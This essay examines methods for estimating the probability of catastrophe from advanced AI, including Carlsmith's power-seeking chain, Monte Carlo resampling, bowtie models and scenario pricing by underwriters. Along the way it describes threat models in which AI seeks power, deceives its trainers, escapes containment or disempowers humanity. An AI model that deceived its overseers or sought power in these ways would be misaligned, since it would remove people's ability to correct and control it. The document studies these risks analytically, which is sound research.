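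The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew a much larger map. It built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and showed how the possible outcomes depend on questions that AI researchers disagree about, such as how suddenly AI will improve and whether safety research will succeed. The project's 2022 summary report was still mainly qualitative. Adding probabilities to such a map is hard because the questions depend on each other. If the answer to one yes-or-no question depends on five others, an expert has to give 32 separate probabilities for it, one for each combination of the other answers, and few people have a distinct opinion about each combination.

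### Carlsmith's six premises

A single chain needs only one probability per step. Joseph Carlsmith used a six-step chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do. Such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended, because power is useful for almost any goal.

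| By 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
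| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe, by which he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could live through such an event, so his estimate is not the probability of extinction.

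The two steps at 40% lower the product the most. For the third step, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and they can restrict those circumstances and test for problems first. For the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of disempowering everyone. The first step relies on forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't defend, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own.

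In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the steps. Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%, which is close to that figure. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made those two steps certain would therefore roughly double the original estimate without becoming more pessimistic about controlling AI.

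Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Much of this instability comes from multiplying six probabilities. If each premise has a probability of 46%, the product is about 1%; at 61% it is about 5%, and at 86% about 40%. People who differ moderately on each premise can therefore reach results that differ fortyfold.

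Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and the reviewers' estimates varied even more. Several were below 1%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave more than 77%. Superforecasters later assigned probabilities to the same premises, and most of their overall estimates were well below Carlsmith's. The reviews help locate disagreements, such as over a premise like the third one, to which Soares gave 95% and Carlsmith gave 40%. They are much less useful for checking the choice of steps, because most reviewers accepted Carlsmith's list and changed only the numbers.

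### Sampling the uncertainty in each step

When people are this unsure of each step, an analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation over the whole range of answers. Bates, a health economist, did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and put the probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%. The essay was an entry in a 2022 contest whose sponsor, a charitable fund, had put the probability at about 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimate.

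Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. They gave a probability for each step in a six-step version of Carlsmith's chain, which assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Averaging the answers to each step and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%. Bates then repeated the calculation 5,000 times by computer, using one respondent's answer, picked at random, for each step instead of the average. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

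The products cluster near zero because a low answer can reduce the product more than a high one can raise it. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. This part of the argument is correct, and Bates was right that people often overlook it.

The 1.6% estimate depends on the choice of average. It is the geometric mean of the odds, which very low answers pull down sharply. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products is 9.65%.

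Bates also used the geometric mean of odds to get the 18.7%, but averaged each step before multiplying. With arithmetic means for each step, the product is 9.74%, almost exactly the arithmetic mean after sampling, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the draws for each step are independent. Taking account of the uncertainty therefore did not change the average risk. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean after the multiplication instead of before it.

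The arithmetic mean is the right average for a decision that depends on the overall probability, such as how much to spend on prevention. Here that mean is 9.65%, which would hardly have surprised the sponsor. A commenter on the essay illustrated the choice of average with a bet that pays only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chance, so the probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. Anyone who took many such bets would win about a quarter of them, which matches the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and a person who relied on it would turn down good bets.

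The sampling method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has found alien civilizations. If there is an even chance that the universe contains 10 billion other civilizations and an even chance that it contains none, the average is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising. That average is a number of civilizations, so it is a poor guide to the probability of finding any. In the AI model, each product is already a probability, so averaging the products gives the overall probability.

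Bates's main defense is that the spread matters more than any average. If a bad electrician may have wired your house, the yearly risk of fire might be 50% if they did and 1% if they didn't. It would make sense to find out who did the wiring before buying insurance based on a figure in between. Bates argues that funders should likewise try to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, since the two cases call for different policies.

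That advice is sensible, but the survey can't show how likely each case is. Bates asked respondents for single numbers, so the spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between people. Two respondents could both give a 50% chance that people can build safe AI, one because she thinks it depends on luck and the other because he thinks it is either easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. Their answers would affect the simulation in the same way, although only the second respondent has two different kinds of world in mind.

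### Mixing one person's answers with another's

The simulation also picks a respondent separately for each step, whereas SaferAI's cyberattack models take all their factors from one expert at a time. Mixing respondents' answers treats the steps as independent and makes the most extreme combinations rarer.

For instance, one person might answer 10% to all six steps and another 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random at each step, the mean product drops to 2.6%.

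In reply to a commenter, Bates calculated how much this mattered in the survey by also multiplying each respondent's own six answers.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Mixing the answers lowers the estimate by less than half, while the choice of average changes it by a factor of six or more. A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the 1.6% estimate rose to about 7%.

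### Do long chains push estimates down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, describes a "multiple-stage fallacy" that could make any long chain misleading. A person lists many stages an event must pass through, gives each one a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, but a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance at the sixth.

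The steps of a cyberattack raise the same problem, because attackers who pass one step are more likely to pass the next. In Carlsmith's chain, if the third step happens, society is probably handling AI badly, so the fourth and fifth steps should get higher probabilities than they would on their own.

Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, and also that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps automatically lowers the final estimate. He raised some later probabilities to account for earlier steps. For example, he says the probability of trillion-dollar damage "goes up a lot" once the second and third steps have happened, but it is hard to know whether he raised it enough.

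Bates's survey also asked respondents to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. Their answers averaged 23.2%, using the geometric mean of odds, which Bates took to be consistent with the 18.7% from the chain. But the 18.7% is a product of averages, so it doesn't describe what individual respondents' answers implied. Multiplying each respondent's own steps and averaging the products in the same way gives 2.3%. A few very low products pull this figure down, and some people skipped questions, but a tenfold gap still suggests that many respondents would not have accepted their own answers to the steps if they had seen the product.

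This doesn't show which answer to trust. Carlsmith replies to the charge of fallacy that a direct forecast also depends on several things all happening, but without listing them. Someone who immediately answers 23% may not have considered that the AI has to escape detection, overcome the human response and stay in power permanently. Some events really do have many requirements, and for those a low product is correct. A person whose two answers differ by a factor of ten should recheck both.

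In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote his six-step argument with fewer premises, and then in terms of things going well instead of badly. But he made the versions' estimates agree with each other, and he admits that this does little to remove bias from someone already used to the six-step version. Giving the different versions to separate groups of people would be a better test.

### Other routes to the same end

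A single chain of steps also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't follow it. Carlsmith counts the risk from power-seeking AI as zero if any step fails, and he recognizes that this makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Systems that lack one of his three properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

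The size of this addition depends on the risk that remains when a step in the chain fails, which happens about 95% of the time with Carlsmith's numbers. If the average risk in those cases is 2%, the total rises by 1.9 percentage points, in line with his own adjustment. If it is 20%, the total rises by 19 points, and the chain accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. An estimate can therefore be accurate at every step and still omit most of the risk, so defending a low total also requires reasons to think that the world is safe when a step fails.

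Soares doubts that it would be, because he thinks survival requires people to get every one of several things right, while many different mistakes could lead to disaster. His own estimate used three steps instead of six. He gave 85% to the arrival of the technology, 95% to the difficulty of making it safe, and 95% to catastrophe after that, for a product of 77%, which he treated as a minimum. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, made the related objection that Carlsmith's chain frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, people could avert a takeover in 2060 and still face one in 2075.

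A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means being about 95% confident that none will happen. The two statements are equivalent, but the 5% figure makes readers wonder whether the story is too specific to come true, while the 95% figure makes them wonder how anyone could be so sure.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, instead of those needed for catastrophe, biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose survival requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones did. The product is 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of catastrophe. Someone reluctant to give any step more than 80% will therefore find catastrophe unlikely in one version and survival unlikely in the other. In either version, some steps may not be necessary. People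 might survive even if safety research fails, for example if the first dangerous systems are too weak to do much harm and governments then ban stronger ones.

Soares's conclusion thus depends more on how he expects people to respond than on the structure of the chain. He thinks few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a serious warning yet weak enough for people to stop, and that society would respond badly to warnings anyway. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. Early incidents could provide evidence about who is right.

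### The 2026 bowtie model

A preprint posted in June 2026 covers several routes to loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, threats that could cause it on the left, and consequences on the right. Barriers on both sides can stop an accident from going further. Here the unwanted event is loss of control, and the six threats include AI that improves itself, AI that deceives its trainers, and deliberate misuse.

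Each threat has a starting probability, which the researchers multiply by the chance that every barrier against it fails. For deceptive AI, the starting probability is 20% and the three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which gives 2.7%. The researchers add up the probabilities for the six threats and use a Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertainty in the inputs. The median probability of losing control is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

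That interval is far too narrow, because the researchers drew each of the 23 inputs on the left side independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. They read the narrowness as a sign that the model is robust. The total would be about 4% with every input at the low end of its range and about 30% with every input at the high end. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because the inputs come from the same few authors and several depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. The researchers concede that barriers might fail together, but they don't model this.

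They also report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and conclude that if people lost control, safeguards would usually keep the harm low to moderate. This misreads their own result, which is the severity after a loss of control multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing it. Dividing by 12.8% gives a severity of about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds together six consequences that can overlap. With the same inputs, the chance of human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction is about 23% if control is lost, or roughly 3% overall.

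The inputs contain almost no new evidence. For the 15% probability that AI starts improving itself uncontrollably, the researchers cite Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10 existential risk from AI, and a survey of AI researchers. The 60% failure rate for containment is based partly on role-playing games in which Yudkowsky pretended to be an AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him. For many other inputs, according to the notes, the source contains no such number and the researchers inferred one. Some of the sources are estimates of the final risk, so the model's agreement with expert opinion is partly circular. The starting probabilities of the six threats affect the result more than anything else in the model. Moving them from the low to the high ends of their ranges raises the total from 8.2% to 17.9%.

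Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also map threats and barriers, but they decline to calculate a probability of extinction. They want separate evidence for each transition, from the first failure to its spread, then to failed containment, and finally to failed recovery. For example, evidence that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't show that it could kill people who live far apart and in very different conditions. They also describe how people could hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way to take them back. A chain of steps built around sudden damage would miss this route. The process need not cause $1 trillion in damage at any stage, so it could fail Carlsmith's fourth step and still end in permanent disempowerment.

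## Arguments over whether catastrophic AI risk can be given a probability

Reviewers of Carlsmith's six-step argument disagreed widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. One response is to look for better evidence, and another is to conclude that the question has no numerical answer, or none reliable enough for a government to act on. Economists and philosophers had much the same argument a century ago about wars and new businesses.

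### Knight, Keynes and the reply from choices

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer faces risk when it can use records of thousands of similar houses to work out how often they burn down, while someone starting an unusual business faces uncertainty because there are no similar cases to count. As Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on AI risk, people facing Knightian uncertainty can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Also in 1921, John Maynard Keynes argued that evidence can support a conclusion to some degree without that degree having a number. His later examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

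By their argument, a numerical probability requires either a record of similar cases or a set of equally likely possibilities, like the faces of a die. There is neither for an AI catastrophe, so the argument implies that it has no numerical probability.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage rejected the first premise. People with no record to consult still have to choose, and their choices reveal how strongly they believe things. Suppose officials can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 billion AI disaster next year. If they care only about average cost, buying it implies they think the disaster's probability is at least 1%, and declining implies they think it is at most 1%. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had assigned a single probability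 to each event. One rule is that if you would prefer A to B whether or not some event happens, you should also prefer A before you know whether it happens.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a practical version of this reply. Risk managers often have to derive imprecise, contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

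However, a choice reflects more than belief. Officials who decline the safeguard may doubt that it works or have no money left. Savage's proof also assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, which is false if the event is human extinction. And a sensible person might break the rules, for example by paying up to 1 cent for a bet that returns a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe, but refusing to sell the same bet for less than 10 cents. No single probability fits both prices, though some formal alternatives to probability allow for them.

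Following the rules of probability protects a person from a sure loss, but it doesn't make their probabilities accurate or bring people to agreement quickly. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 60%, and both then learn something that they agree is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Their probabilities rise to 9% and 94%. Evidence that they interpret in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the second person's odds remain about 150 times the first's. Their probabilities will end up close together only if the evidence is overwhelming, and that evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

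Ramsey's side is right that anyone can have a probability for an AI catastrophe. It doesn't follow that anyone else should rely on it.

### Can such a number justify a costly policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability. Their argument is about what governments may do with it:

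1. A government that imposes a costly restriction, such as a limit on publishing AI models for anyone to download, must be able to justify it to people who reasonably disagree.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a theory they both trust, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.
3. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have no similar events, no such theory and no relevant record.
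4. Estimates of that probability therefore can't justify costly restrictions.

Most of the essay defends the third premise. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that every choice of reference class involves judgment and that AI differs from other cases only in degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer counts, and insurers can tolerate that much variation.

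Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact, even though none has occurred in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the relationship between energy and frequency to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to destroy agriculture. Researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain. This assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

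The remaining basis for a probability is the forecasters' own judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the report's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

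They argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events from a forecaster's track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

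This conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough with the first scoring rule, and about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A simpler test would also catch gross exaggeration. By the 3/*n* rule, someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which happens, has probably overestimated the risk. But nobody can test whether a forecaster who passes such tests on dam failures and stock market crashes also forecasts AI extinction well. The lack of similar events is therefore a more serious problem than the scoring.

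They also suspect that the estimates are too high. In their view, self-selection affects forecasters as well as AI specialists, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report a high one. But reporting a high estimate isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, and otherwise thinks it is 1%, should report about 0.1%, which is a thousand times their most likely value but the right average for calculating expected harm.

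An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus published a reply that mainly argues probabilities are useful. It describes a skeptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The skeptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day, while the worrier sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the skeptic might therefore raise the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, and the worrier only to 10.2%. Stating the numbers shows which events the two disagree about and what would change their minds.

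The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent, which happens to support the reply. A 1% chance of the attack, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction if it happens, gives a probability of one in 100,000. That is ten times the skeptic's starting figure for extinction by any route. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the skeptic had said "very unlikely" each time.

The reply also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a probability of 34% in mid-December and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen. This supports the use of forecasting in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works there. The example doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are accurate enough to justify a ban.

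A reader who commented on the essay raised a more damaging objection. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. That judgment about the same unprecedented event has no reference class or track record to support it either.

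The essay answers that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and it gives some protection against governments that act on weak evidence. But a rule about who must persuade whom doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. It also has less force against policies that restrict nobody, such as funding research or preparing for emergencies. And people whom an AI system might kill have a claim on the government too, since they did not agree to the danger. The essay gives equally good reasons to distrust a confident estimate of 10% and a confident claim that the risk is negligible.

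### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A different argument applies only to very small estimates. Someone who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

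Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

| | Probability of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

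The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second row, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Scientists probably make serious mistakes in more than 1 in 1,000 papers. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all faced the same scrutiny as leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting.

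Mistakes can occur in the theory, the model that applies it, or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. As for arithmetic, hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

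The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched one on, an analysis put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the anthropic shadow. (Thomas's criticism of that idea may apply to this correction too.) With the gap fixed, the bound fell to less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held even though the argument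 for it was flawed.

Even smaller figures don't help, because the argument behind them could still be flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. If the argument had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and a disaster would then have a one-in-a-trillion chance, the combined probability would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10 million billion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. The best way to reduce the chance of relying on a flawed argument is to add others that don't depend on it. Mangano and a colleague did this in their published analysis, arguing that black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that neutral ones capable of consuming the Earth quickly would already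 have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. As with reactor pumps, this only works well if the arguments can't all fail for the same reason.

Ord and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that errors could make the true risk lower as well as higher. This is true of moderate estimates, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, nearly every other possible value is higher. The second is that by this reasoning nobody should dare to drop a pencil. They answer that dropping it is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The third is that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and people should accept the one-in-a-billion figure, the remaining 10% chance that it is right still gives a total risk of about one in 10 million.

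The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody can measure. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the total probability from one in a million to two in a billion. A reasonable starting estimate is the probability you would have given before hearing the argument, since a worthless argument shouldn't change it. That probability may be very low for colliders, but people's estimates differ widely for an AI system much more capable than any before it.

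Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are too high for this problem to matter in the same way. If Carlsmith's argument gives 5% and has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, the total could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, depending on how high the risk is if the argument is wrong. The formula is more relevant to a developer who claims to have shown that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against forecasters. They argue that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for that has to guess. They are right, but a guess of one in a million is still better than a calculation that leaves out the possibility of error.

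Another worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny chance of disaster seems to justify any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses this worry for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody has a good reason to believe those probabilities.

### Catastrophes nobody has thought of

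Knight assumed that people could at least list what might happen, but Carpenter and colleagues argue that they can't do this for advanced AI. They say that assigning probabilities requires a set of separate events that people can describe. Because there are many possible AI catastrophes that no one has thought of, they argue, probability "loses much of its meaning" when applied to the whole set. People compound this difficulty by assuming that nothing will be worse than the worst event on record, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

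The conclusion goes too far. Either AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 or it doesn't, and a forecaster can give each outcome a probability without listing the ways the first could happen. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category similarly covers whatever a longer list leaves out. But a forecaster who can't describe most of the ways has little basis for the number, and an insurer or regulator can do little with it. That makes Carpenter and colleagues' proposal useful even to someone who rejects their argument.

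They propose alternating between two groups. One writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to a running total, publishes it with the story, and commissions another story. They model this on an exercise in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one attack, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the wind, and the time, 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday.

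Their version for AI might describe a terrorist who asks a chemistry model for a cheap poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces of it on seats in the New York subway. The details should help the underwriters estimate costs and show where someone could have intervened, for example by monitoring requests to such models or access to laboratories. Keeping the two groups apart is meant to stop a frightening story from raising estimates of how likely it is.

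The formal model treats each kind of catastrophe as a series of sudden losses. If kind *k* occurs λₖ times a year on average and costs ξₖ each time, then

expected yearly loss = the sum of λₖ × ξₖ over every kind observed or imagined so far

Suppose underwriters price three invented scenarios: a $5 billion loss with a yearly rate of 1 in 50, a $40 billion loss with a rate of 1 in 200, and a $500 billion loss with a rate of 1 in 1,000. They add $0.1 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.5 billion to the expected yearly loss, for a total of $0.8 billion. In the model, an analyst who writes no scenarios counts only a share π of this total. If π is a quarter, that analyst counts $0.2 billion and misses $0.6 billion.

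The model depends on some strong assumptions:

- Catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, so one makes another no more likely. Carpenter and colleagues admit that real attacks often come in bursts, for instance after criminals discover a new weakness.
- Each round of scenario writing is independent of the others.
- The average loss is finite, which is not true of some heavy-tailed distributions.
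- The underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero.
- The decision-maker cares only about expected loss, not about how widely the losses could vary.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about errors. The analyst who writes no scenarios underestimates the risk only relative to the underwriters' total, which the model treats as the standard. If the underwriters' figures are ten times too high, that analyst may be closer to the truth. The mathematics therefore shows how good scenario estimates would help, but not whether underwriters can produce them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest testing this by trying the process.

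A detailed story is also hard to price because the chance of a bomb at that corner in Atlanta, at that hour, with that wind, is practically zero. Underwriters have to decide which wider group of attacks the story represents, such as car bombs in Atlanta or radioactive attacks anywhere. The Treasury's exercise avoids this problem because it collects only loss estimates. If two stories represent overlapping groups, adding their probabilities counts some catastrophes twice.

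The total leaves out scenarios that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues don't estimate how likely these are, and they warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. The unimagined scenarios may also be the most dangerous, because an AI system working against its overseers would have a reason to choose an action they had not thought of. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which would also keep them from terrorists but would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

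### False precision and vague words

Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers make matters worse. People are used to probabilities that come from data, so they trust "3%" more than "I'm worried", even if the forecaster has no more evidence for it. They argue that experts express a vague fear as a number, which policymakers then interpret as a vague fear again. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Rowe and Beard also accept that quantification breeds overconfidence, and that a bad estimate can lead to worse decisions than none.

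Verbal estimates of likelihood rest on the same guesses as numerical ones and are harder to check. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer published the percentages that 23 NATO officers assigned to phrases expressing likelihood, and their answers for the same phrases differed widely. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines its terms, but its "very unlikely" covers 0 to 10%, so it fits both an estimate of 9% and an estimate of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a number to object to Khan's remark. They would want a probability about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015%, before calling anyone an optimist.

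A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but readers misuse it too. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that puts the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. They warn that policymakers may take such a wide range as proof that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, or may pick one figure from it and treat that as the prediction. They think the high upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention.

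How much these arguments matter depends on how the probabilities were produced. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no published estimate of human extinction used a rigorous method suited to the task. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources on extinction and related catastrophes. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues also informally rated the methods on how well they use evidence and handle uncertainty, how easily a small research team can apply them, and how useful the results are.

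| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

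The methods that handle uncertainty best are hard to use, which helps explain why researchers so often settle for opinions. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended replacing simple surveys with structured elicitation. But a clear method doesn't guarantee agreement. They describe two analyses that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from the same kind of influenza research, and the estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. They also think researchers hide their uncertainty and reasoning to protect their reputations, since a confident figure seems more credible and others can't check reasoning they haven't seen for mistakes.

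How accurate a probability needs to be depends on its use, and Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses in their earlier working paper. Insurers, and officials comparing the costs and benefits of a policy, need an accurate probability. Someone deciding which danger to tackle first may need to know only which is more likely. Groups that want to work together may need only an upper or lower limit that they all accept. Ord also presents his published estimates as approximate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they show the right order of magnitude but are not precise, and adds that readers could still anchor on them too strongly.

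Ranking dangers by likelihood can mislead, though. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, points out that the probability depends on how severe an event has to be to count. Priorities also depend on how much spending can reduce each danger. Suppose two equally bad dangers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, and the same budget could cut the first by a twentieth or the second by half. Spending it on the first would remove 0.15 percentage points of risk, and spending it on the second would remove 0.5, so the less likely danger should come first. A single figure for the chance of AI catastrophe doesn't show how much any policy would reduce that chance.

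Rowe and Beard warn that people produce some figures to raise awareness or justify more research, and that others then use them to allocate money. A survey median of 10% may be enough to show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but an official who multiplies it by 8 billion lives to set a budget is treating it as a measurement of the risk.

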